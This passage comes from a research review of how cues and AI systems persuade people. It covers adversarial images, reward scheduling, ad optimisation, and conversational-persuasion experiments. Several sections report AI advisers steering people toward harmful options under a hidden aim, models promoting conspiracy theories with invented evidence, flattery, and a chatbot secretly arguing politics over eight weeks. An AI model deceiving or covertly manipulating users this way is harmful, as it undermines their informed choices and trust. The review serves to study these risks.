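Bryan and colleagues objected that these primaries were dull contests in which being a voter had little appeal, and that many of the calls came too long before election day. They later argued that other reasonable analyses of the same data did show an effect. But Gerber and two colleagues ran another experiment designed to answer the objections about timing and interest, and again found no advantage for the noun. If the wording helps at all, it helps only under narrow conditions, and the original gains of 11 to 14 points were almost certainly far too large.

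Even the original explanation depends on more than association. A person has to want to be the kind of citizen who votes, and the survey openly asks about it. This resembles the goal defence of behavioural priming, and it limits a persuader in the same way.

### The effects side by side

The estimates below use different scales and outcomes, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The table gives figures corrected for selective reporting where these exist.

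| Cue | Best estimate | Replication record | Outcome moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and emotion words | Correlation of 0.88 between national and global patterns | Very strong | Which emotions people match with a colour |
| Red and attraction | 0.13 SD, possibly zero | Preregistered replications found no reliable effect | Ratings of photographs |
| Red and test scores | About zero | Early effects shrank in later studies | None reliably |
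| Emotional music and pictures in political advertising | Unclear; whole advertisements moved vote intentions by 0.7 points | Few close tests of music and pictures alone | Interest in voting and candidate preference |
| Video instead of text | Small for attitudes, larger for belief that an event happened | Consistent across 72 clips | Belief in events, and attitudes slightly |
| Graphic cigarette warnings | 6 points more quit attempts than with text | One large trial | Real attempts to quit |
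| Blending in the voter's face | Clearest for unfamiliar candidates, none for strong partisans | Three experiments, mainly one team | Stated preference between candidates |
| Optimistic rather than pessimistic AI agent | €0.60 out of €10, possibly zero | One experiment | Trust, but not reliably donations |
| Emotional picture before an AI chat | About €1 less out of €10 | One experiment, with no effect on a second donation task | Imaginary donations |
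| Lives saved or lives lost | 0.60 SD | Very strong | Hypothetical choices |
| Benefits or costs in health messages | 0.06 SD | 93 pooled studies | Mostly attitudes and intentions |
| Crime as a beast or a virus | Between zero and 18 points, probably near the low end | Mixed | Preferred crime policy |
| "Be a voter" or "vote" | About zero | Large field test found no effect | None reliably |

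## Can optimisation find stimuli that people would not design?

Psychologists, designers or campaign staff thought up nearly every cue in the experiments so far. If those cues had little effect, it may be because people are bad at guessing which ones will work. An optimiser can instead test combinations that no designer would consider, either on people or on a model that stands in for them, and keep whatever raises the response.

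### Testing versions on people

Advertising software already tests different versions of a message on people. If an online shop has several headlines, the software shows each one to a random share of visitors and counts the clicks. It can pick the best headline at the end of the test, or gradually show the more successful headlines to more visitors as the test runs.

This method needs a lot of people. If the true response rates of two versions are p₁ and p₂, the number of people who must see each version is roughly:

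n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 50 to 51 percent, the shop would need about 39,000 people per version. Most adverts have far lower response rates, and a similar proportional rise then takes more people to detect. The shop would need about 315,000 people per version to detect a rise in clicks from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, and about 1.2 million for a rise to 2.05 percent. A big retailer has enough visitors for tests of this size, but a candidate for mayor has too few.

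An optimiser can make progress without this much certainty, because it only has to choose well more often than badly. But it will usually overestimate how well its winners perform. Suppose a shop shows 100 headlines to 10,000 people each, and every headline has a true click rate of 2.0 percent. The best headline will score about 2.35 percent by luck alone, and the shop may think it has raised clicks by almost a fifth.

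If the headlines' true rates differ slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, the top scorer will show a rate of about 2.37 percent, but its true rate will be about 2.04 percent on average. The search used a million views and found a better headline, but the real gain is about a ninth of the apparent one. The shop can find this out by testing the winner again on new people.

Tailoring a message to one person is harder still, because one person provides so little data. If a woman makes 100 similar choices, half after seeing one version of a message and half after seeing another, the test can reliably detect only a huge effect, such as a rise from 50 to about 76 percent. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take about 78,000 choices. At 20 a day, that is more than ten years, by which time her tastes would have changed and she would be bored of the messages.

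A system can get round this by learning from people who resemble her. That works for tastes she shares with them, such as a liking for dogs, but not for private associations, such as with a phrase her late father used.

### Searching a model of people

A good proxy model could ease both limits. It can score thousands of versions with little compute, and it can give each version the same score every time, so chance doesn't affect the ranking. If the proxy is a neural network, the optimiser can also calculate how to change each pixel of an image to raise the score, which click data can't show directly. A model trained on data from thousands of other people might need only a short history from an individual to make a useful prediction about them.

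Testing 10,000 versions on 39,000 people each would take 390 million people. If a proxy could pick out the five most promising versions, testing only those would take about 200,000.

Every proxy is wrong about some stimuli, and an optimiser that keeps the highest scorers will tend to keep the ones the proxy overrates. Running the proxy again doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake each time. The harder the optimiser searches, the more likely it is to reach stimuli unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's predictions are least reliable.

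A model can also predict people well without being a good stand-in for them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. In one task, people choose repeatedly between two options, and the better option changes from time to time. A crude model that predicts people will repeat their last choice does reasonably well, because people often do. But when the crude model makes its own choices, it keeps picking the same option whether or not it is rewarded. An optimiser that used it as a proxy would get no information about how rewards change people's choices.

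### Pictures altered to fool people

Some of the clearest evidence that a proxy search can affect people comes from vision experiments published between 2018 and 2023. Engineers had discovered that tiny changes to a photograph's pixels could make a neural network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. Pictures altered to fool one network, called adversarial examples, often fooled others too, so researchers wondered whether they might also fool people.

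Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to fool ten networks at once. They also blurred the networks' input to mimic human peripheral vision. Thirty-eight people saw pictures for 63 or 71 ms each, followed by a series of masks, and had to say which of two things each picture showed. In the most revealing test, neither answer was right. For example, a person might see an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "dog" and "cat".

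In all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes), people chose the same answer as the networks more than half the time. They also made more mistakes when the right answer was available. A later paper, probably reporting the same data, puts the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points compared with pictures that had the same alteration upside down. Turning the alteration upside down spoils the picture about as much without pushing it towards the wrong answer. But with unlimited time, people could generally see what the pictures showed.

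Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, gave people longer to look. People saw each picture for about a second, with no mask, and had up to four seconds to answer. The researchers tried to make human faces look like monkey faces. For their best method, they recorded how 22 neurons in one monkey responded to about 1,000 pictures, fitted a neural network to predict those responses, and altered human faces until the network predicted the response to a monkey face.

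At the strongest setting, people called the altered human faces monkeys 64 percent of the time. Untargeted distortions of the same strength, such as blurring and scrambling, produced this mistake at most 14 percent of the time. That is the fair comparison, rather than 50 percent, because people rarely mistake an ordinary human face for a monkey. The changes to the faces at this setting were easy to see, with a typical pixel differing by about 28 of 255 brightness levels.

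The choice of proxy made a large difference. Pictures altered to fool ordinary vision networks mostly failed on people, though changes more than 100 times smaller, by Yuan and colleagues' measure, were enough to fool the networks. Optimisation was also not always the best method. The best way to make a monkey's face look human was to blend in a human face, which worked 77 percent of the time and which anyone with photo software could do.

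*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested much smaller changes with no time limit. About 390 people took part in each of three online experiments. They saw two almost identical versions of a photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given thing, such as a cat. Sometimes the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette.

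When pictures were changed by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, people in one experiment picked the version the networks scored higher 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A neural network that had played no part in making the pictures picked it 85 percent of the time. Across changes of 2 to 16 levels, people averaged about 4 to 6 percentage points above chance. In one experiment, people saw the same pair under two different questions, such as which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so the effect was not just a matter of one version being sharper or uglier.

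This is good evidence that people respond very slightly to patterns that look like noise. But the setting made the effect easier to detect, because the two versions were otherwise the same and people had nothing else to base their answers on. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few mistakes.

Some earlier claims of agreement between people and networks were weaker than they looked. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of pictures and answer options. Many people had apparently made educated guesses from features such as colour.

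Better proxies can produce much larger effects. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, 2023) used networks trained to resist adversarial examples to design small changes to images. These changes often altered what people reported seeing, and could push them towards a category the researchers had chosen. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary networks had little effect. We can therefore infer little from one proxy's weak result about the effects a better one could produce.

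These experiments all changed what a picture seemed to show, which is much less than changing what someone buys or believes. Someone who thinks one omelette looks slightly more like a cat doesn't want it any more or less. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make them look untrustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues left open whether the method could do that. It would need a model that predicts how trustworthy a face looks instead of one that recognises cats, and that model could be trained on people's ratings of faces. The altered photograph would then have to compete with everything else voters know about the politician.

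### Steering repeated choices

Proxy search has also changed what people choose in a simple game. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) had people repeatedly choose between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether they had won a reward. Each square had exactly 25 rewards, but an AI system controlled when they were available, to get people to prefer one square.

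The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. The AI system practised on this proxy because practising on people would have taken far too long. When it played against 157 new people, they chose the target square 70 percent of the time. The proxy had chosen it 76 percent of the time, so the system was somewhat less effective against real people.

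In simulations, the system rewarded the target square when the player was likely to choose it. It placed rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of those went uncollected. Players would then reasonably conclude that the target square gave more rewards. The system misled them by controlling the evidence they saw, without relying on their associations with a square or a smiling face.

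Two other games gave mixed results. In a test of attention, people pressed a key for one shape and held back for another. When the system rearranged the order of the shapes, people made 11.7 mistakes in 350 attempts instead of 9.5. In a game about trust, people decided how much money to send to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. When the system played the partner and tried to earn as much as possible, it used a method familiar to swindlers. It returned generous amounts at first, then less and less, and kept everything in the last round.

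The choice of proxy also mattered here. The system trained on human data got a simulated learner that followed a simple textbook rule to choose the target option only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A system trained on the textbook learner got the model of human players to choose the target 58 percent of the time.

People can design an equally good strategy by hand. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to bias choices in the same kind of game, again with 25 rewards on each side. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that the winner was an algorithm based on a psychological hunch, and that people chose its target 69.8 percent of the time.

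The algorithm was based on a hunch that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. It gave rewards on the target side at regular intervals that slowly grew, and broke the pattern when the player switched sides. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the competitors, says the idea came from colleagues who tried earlier versions and kept remarking that they had figured out the logic. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 rewards on average, while those who favoured one side won about 25.

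*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) seems to conclude the opposite from the same competition, that mathematical models work better than psychological principles. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) adds that the best schedule came from a model that combines several habits, such as following trends and sticking with the last choice. The conclusions probably differ because the competition had two tracks. In one, entrants fixed the order of rewards in advance, and the model probably won that track. In the other, the algorithm could react to each choice, and the hand-written entry beat every entry in both tracks. Reacting to the player seems to have helped, since the same competitors' best fixed schedule reached only about 64 percent.

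The winning algorithm had an effect of 1.16 SD, far larger than most effects in this field. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges, small changes in how an option is presented, at 0.04 SD after correcting for publication bias. But the game gave the algorithm unusual power. It controlled the result of every choice, the two options were otherwise identical, and players had no other source of information. An app that decides which offers, matches or likes a user receives has some of the same power, but a persuader who can only send messages does not.

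### Product photographs tuned on AI judges

Shopping photographs are closer to real persuasion. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) studied which pictures sway AI shopping agents, and then showed the results to people. They started with 100 pictures each of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An AI image editor made a more appealing version of each while keeping the product or person the same. AI judges then compared versions and explained their choices, a language model turned the explanations into new editing instructions, and the editor revised the pictures, for up to 30 rounds.

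The researchers compared three search methods, and 154 people took part in the human studies. The table shows how often people chose each kind of picture when choosing between pictures of two different items, such as two hotels. A kind that did no better than the others would score 50 percent.

| Search method | Original | First edit, before the search | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30% | 62% | 62% |
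| VisualFeedbackDescent | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization | 29% | 59% | 66% |

Edits that appealed to AI models clearly appealed to people too, but most of the improvement came from the first edit, before any search. The search added a reliable gain with only one of the three methods. It added about 7 points with the competitive method, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and nothing with VisualTextGrad.

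People did not share the AI models' finer preferences. When nine AI models compared the final pictures from the three methods, they chose those from the competitive method 54 to 77 percent of the time and those from VisualTextGrad 13 to 31 percent. People chose pictures from these two methods 52 and 51 percent of the time, respectively. The human study was too small to detect slight differences, but a gap as large as the models' would have been obvious. The AI judges were therefore a useful proxy for whether a photograph looked attractive, but a poor guide to which of several attractive photographs people would prefer.

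The changes the search found were also fairly ordinary. It added plants, warm lighting and better furniture to hotels, showed houses at twilight with lush gardens, and put job candidates in business clothes. A good estate agent would have suggested similar changes. An unconstrained search might find stranger ones, but this one had to keep the pictures plausible.

Some of these edits also changed the apparent facts. Preferring a hotel room for its nicer armchairs is sensible, but someone who does so has been misinformed if the armchairs don't exist. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could rationally make an option more attractive, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from association and how much from false information. People also chose between pictures without buying anything, while real shoppers would also consider prices and reviews.

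The same technology could also be used as a defence. Cherep and colleagues had an AI editor even out irrelevant differences between two pictures, such as lighting and background, before people compared them. After three rounds of editing, people chose the tuned picture less often. A shopping site or browser could do the same, though the editor might also remove details that shoppers want to see.

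### AI-made advertisements

Experiments with advertisements have mostly tested whether AI can match human writers, which is easier than finding something no human would write. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) had people choose among four advertisements, two written by a language model and two by people. Each pair had one advertisement aimed at open-minded people and one aimed at anxious people. The AI-written pair got 51.1 percent of the choices and the human-written pair 48.9 percent. The most popular single advertisement was written by a human and got about 32 percent. The study measured participants' choices, not clicks on live advertisements.

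*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) tested 2,000 live advertisements on the social network X, some made by pairs of people and the rest by people working with an AI agent. Overall, the two kinds performed about equally well. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which appears to describe the same test, reports 400 campaigns in separate areas, with five advertisements competing in each.

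The campaigns had about five million views in total, or roughly 2,500 per advertisement. Those are enough views to compare two large groups of advertisements, but far too few to identify the best advertisement reliably. Nobody had used click data to improve the advertisements either, so their similar performance is little evidence of what an optimiser could do.

Meta has run a trial much closer to that. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Daniel Jiang and colleagues trained a language model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisers' text. They used the performance of earlier advertisements to build a proxy that scored new text, and trained AdLlama to raise its score. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, they compared it with a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama's click rate was 6.7 percent higher, which would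 turn a rate of 2.0 percent into about 2.13 percent.

That is a real gain from a proxy search, measured on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. It would be worth a great deal of money to a company of Meta's size, but it is small for any one person. The result was only just statistically significant, so the true gain could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly 13 percent. The trial measured clicks, not sales, and didn't separate the associations of particular words from other reasons to click, such as a clearer description of the offer.

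## What makes AI persuasion work when it works?

Experiments on conversation have come closer than the AdLlama trial to explaining why AI persuades. AI seems to change opinions most when it makes many factual claims, which people can read and think about even if they can't check them on the spot.

### Which changes make a model more persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model trying to change their view, and then rated the policy again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points compared with a control group.

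The researchers varied the models and their instructions to see what affected persuasion. They also looked at post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge body of text.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
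| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A proxy model choosing each reply, for open models | 2.3 |
| The same, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than every other strategy the researchers tried, including storytelling. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views at length.

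Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, helps explain this ranking. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade better, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across the conditions in the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasive effect.

The proxy model is the part of the study most relevant to involuntary associations, because the system used it to optimise replies. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person would change their mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. If an odd choice of words strongly influenced people, this search could have found it, but only among replies that a language model would normally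 write.

The search added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. The 0.30 rate comes from comparing instructions and may not carry over exactly, but it leaves most of the gain unexplained. The proxy may have selected more relevant claims, clearer explanations or more appealing words.

Models that made more claims also tended to get more of them wrong. Automated fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 percent when it was instructed to use facts and evidence, and 78 percent otherwise. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 22 claims per conversation, about 30 percent of which were inaccurate.

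Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the errors were a by-product of making many claims and did not themselves persuade people. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how much lying can persuade people.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations, most of them about ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

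AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a non-political chat. Debaters moved them by 8.3 points, winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and members of the public by 4.7.

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be due to chance. In the same experiment, the researchers made some of the AI models reply about as briefly and slowly as a debater.

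| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Slowed and shortened AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People who talked to the restricted AI gave ratings about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only half as much.

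Emphatic wording did not explain the AI's advantage. An earlier study had linked an AI's success to maximisers, words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In these conversations, the AI used fewer of them than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for them did not shrink its lead. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

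When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

### What a correlation of averages can prove

Across 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader or model, a line fitted to average claim density predicted 89% of the variation in average persuasion (R² = 0.89). Each group's average covers hundreds of conversations, which removes most of the differences between individuals. The number of claims in a single conversation would predict that person's change of mind much less accurately.

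The comparison with the restricted AI is stronger evidence of cause, because participants were randomly assigned to a version. It shows that writing long messages quickly makes AI more persuasive, but not that the claims are the reason, because the restriction also removed explanations, examples and qualifications, and gave people more time between messages to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words, which supports the idea that claims matter, but they did not assign the number of claims at random. A cleaner experiment would fix the length and speed of the replies and vary only the number of claims.

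Claim density explains one comparison poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. So the debaters persuaded more per claim, perhaps by choosing better claims or answering objections more directly.

If the number of claims does cause persuasion, it may be because each claim adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims themselves. A persuader could exploit this mental shortcut, but it would still depend on people seeing the claims and taking them as evidence.

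### From opinions to donations

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to donate real money. After a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

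The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, but this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of information. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, including how much it stirred their emotions and helped them plan to act. The researchers also cite earlier work in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, though they were good at changing opinions.

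*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. The chatbots shared more facts than the human advisers, and people found them more convincing, but donations were about the same in all three groups. This doesn't contradict the Save the Children result, because advisers who aren't all pushing for the same outcome may move people in different directions. It does show that neither a high claim density nor a convincing manner is enough to change what people do.

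### A hidden aim, with and without tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing psychological tricks directly. Its 233 participants considered imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after talking to an AI adviser running on GPT-4o.

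The adviser had three versions. The first tried to help. The second had a hidden aim. Under its instructions, it scored 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. The third had the same aim, plus a list of established influence tactics such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 13 percent of the time with the helpful adviser, 42.3 percent with the adviser that had a hidden aim, and 41.5 percent with the one that also had tactics. In the financial scenarios, people switched about 60 percent of the time with either manipulative adviser. The preprint gives two figures for the helpful adviser, 28 and 36 percent, both far lower.

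The tactics therefore had no clear effect beyond that of the hidden aim. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports the same conclusion from the published version. If anything, the tactics made the adviser's motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29 percent of people whose adviser used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 percent of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim.

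The experiment tested whether a ready-made list of psychological tactics improves on what the model already does, so it doesn't prove that such tactics are useless. The adviser without the list was also given each participant's personality traits and instructed to consider their vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. It may well have used charm or urgency anyway. With roughly 40 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit.

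The overall effect is also easy to misread as larger than it is. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that people chose bad options "five to eight times more often", but those figures are odds ratios. A rise from 13 to 42 percent multiplies the odds by about five, but the share of people by only a little more than three.

Experts are vulnerable to hidden aims too. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, had 225 physicians work through anonymised cases from their own field with an AI assistant. When the assistant was secretly steering them towards harmful options, they chose one at 49 percent of the targeted decisions, compared with 2 percent when it was steering them towards correct ones. An agent doesn't need to lie to have this kind of influence,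 since 50 data analysts followed an honest agent's randomly assigned preference 86 percent of the time, as Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

Flattery is one emotional tactic with a measurable effect, but information seems to outweigh it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) tested AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. On average, people moved away from their initial leanings, even though the AI flattered them and favoured arguments for those leanings. Most experts surveyed by the researchers had expected the advice to entrench them. Making the AI more sycophantic reduced this shift.

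### Messages matched to personality

An adviser that knows someone's personality might find words that appeal to them in particular. The best-known evidence comes from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 people in the first experiment tended to prefer the advertisement that matched their openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, but matching on agreeableness made no clear difference.

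The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 471 people, though the links were weaker. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities didn't noticeably reduce the effect. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar result for real political advertisements, which people rated as more persuasive when the text matched how open they were to new experiences.

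Most of this evidence is people's judgments about which advertisement is more persuasive, though some of it is about how much they would spend. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, describes personality-matched advertisements that raised what people said they would pay for a trip to Rome by $117. But it also describes an experiment in which matching a message to the reader's political stance had no effect.

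Later, larger tests found a much smaller benefit from personalisation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving the model personal data added 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average, and no method added more than one point. The data included people's own explanations of their views and, in some versions, their age, party and ideology. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that a good generic message often persuades nearly as well as a personalised one.

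Personalisation can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both. A system that guesses people's traits from their browsing will sometimes guess wrong, and the resulting losses would offset part of an already small gain.

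None of these tests used the sort of private history that would reveal one person's associations. They show that a personality score or a party label adds little. A system with years of someone's messages might do better, but those messages would also show which arguments that person finds convincing, so even a large gain wouldn't show that associations were responsible.

### Claims do not have to be true

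Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better with true claims than with false ones in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised people's belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. About 91 percent of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check, but people thought the AI that promoted them had better arguments and gave them more new information.

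The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to debunk them hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its previous effect. It could still persuade people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them.

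The number of relevant, checkable claims barely changed, at about 12 or 13 per conversation in all three experiments, so the content of the claims matters as well as the number. Inventing evidence seems to have helped here, although it made no difference in the 2025 study of political issues. This may be because many true facts support each side of an argument about housing policy, but very few support the claim that aircraft trails are part of a secret plot to control people.

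Some newer models were even better at promoting conspiracy theories. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. But that correction came immediately and from someone who knew exactly what the AI had got wrong, which would rarely happen outside a laboratory.

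### Pictures, voices and long acquaintance

All of these conversations took place in text, mostly between strangers and for a few minutes. Text conveys facts much better than it conveys a warm voice or a frightening picture. An experimenter who tests AI only in text may therefore conclude that facts are what matters because the experiment barely tested other influences.

The existing evidence on pictures and video only modestly supports this objection. Wittenberg and colleagues found that political video changed attitudes only slightly more than a transcript, and pictures of polar bears did not help an AI agent raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a large study in which adding skilled, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. But none of these experiments used an optimiser to adjust pictures or a voice to each person's reactions during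 a conversation.

The effect of long acquaintance with an AI is a more serious gap in the evidence. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and millions of people talk to the same AI system every day. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, by about 4 points. These are only correlations, but they suggest that familiarity with AI doesn't automatically make people easier to persuade. Trust in one assistant, built over months of good advice, could have a different effect. It would make that assistant's factual claims more persuasive, as well as its tone.

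## Can AI influence people without their noticing?

Someone who has trusted an assistant for months might not notice if it began to argue for a policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of persuasion in a field experiment and found a very small effect. Experiments with writing assistants and a coding agent have found larger effects. In all of these experiments, people could read every word that influenced them, and nothing was displayed subliminally. They didn't notice the AI's aim, its effect on them, or the source of their own reasons.

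### A hidden aim

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and the other standard features of a product like ChatGPT. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For about four weeks, participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

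The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for an eight-week experiment, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. In the stealth group, the chatbot had a confidential instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could bring up UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only after the conversation had touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation.

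The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn. The table compares each kind of persuasion with no persuasion and gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
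|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI, from three questions | 0.034 SD (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Share taking the argued side on a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Feeling that the chatbot was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

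The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was significant on the preregistered one-sided test but borderline on the usual two-sided test. In seven weekly surveys during the study, the stealth group never differed reliably from the others and showed no sign of an effect building up.

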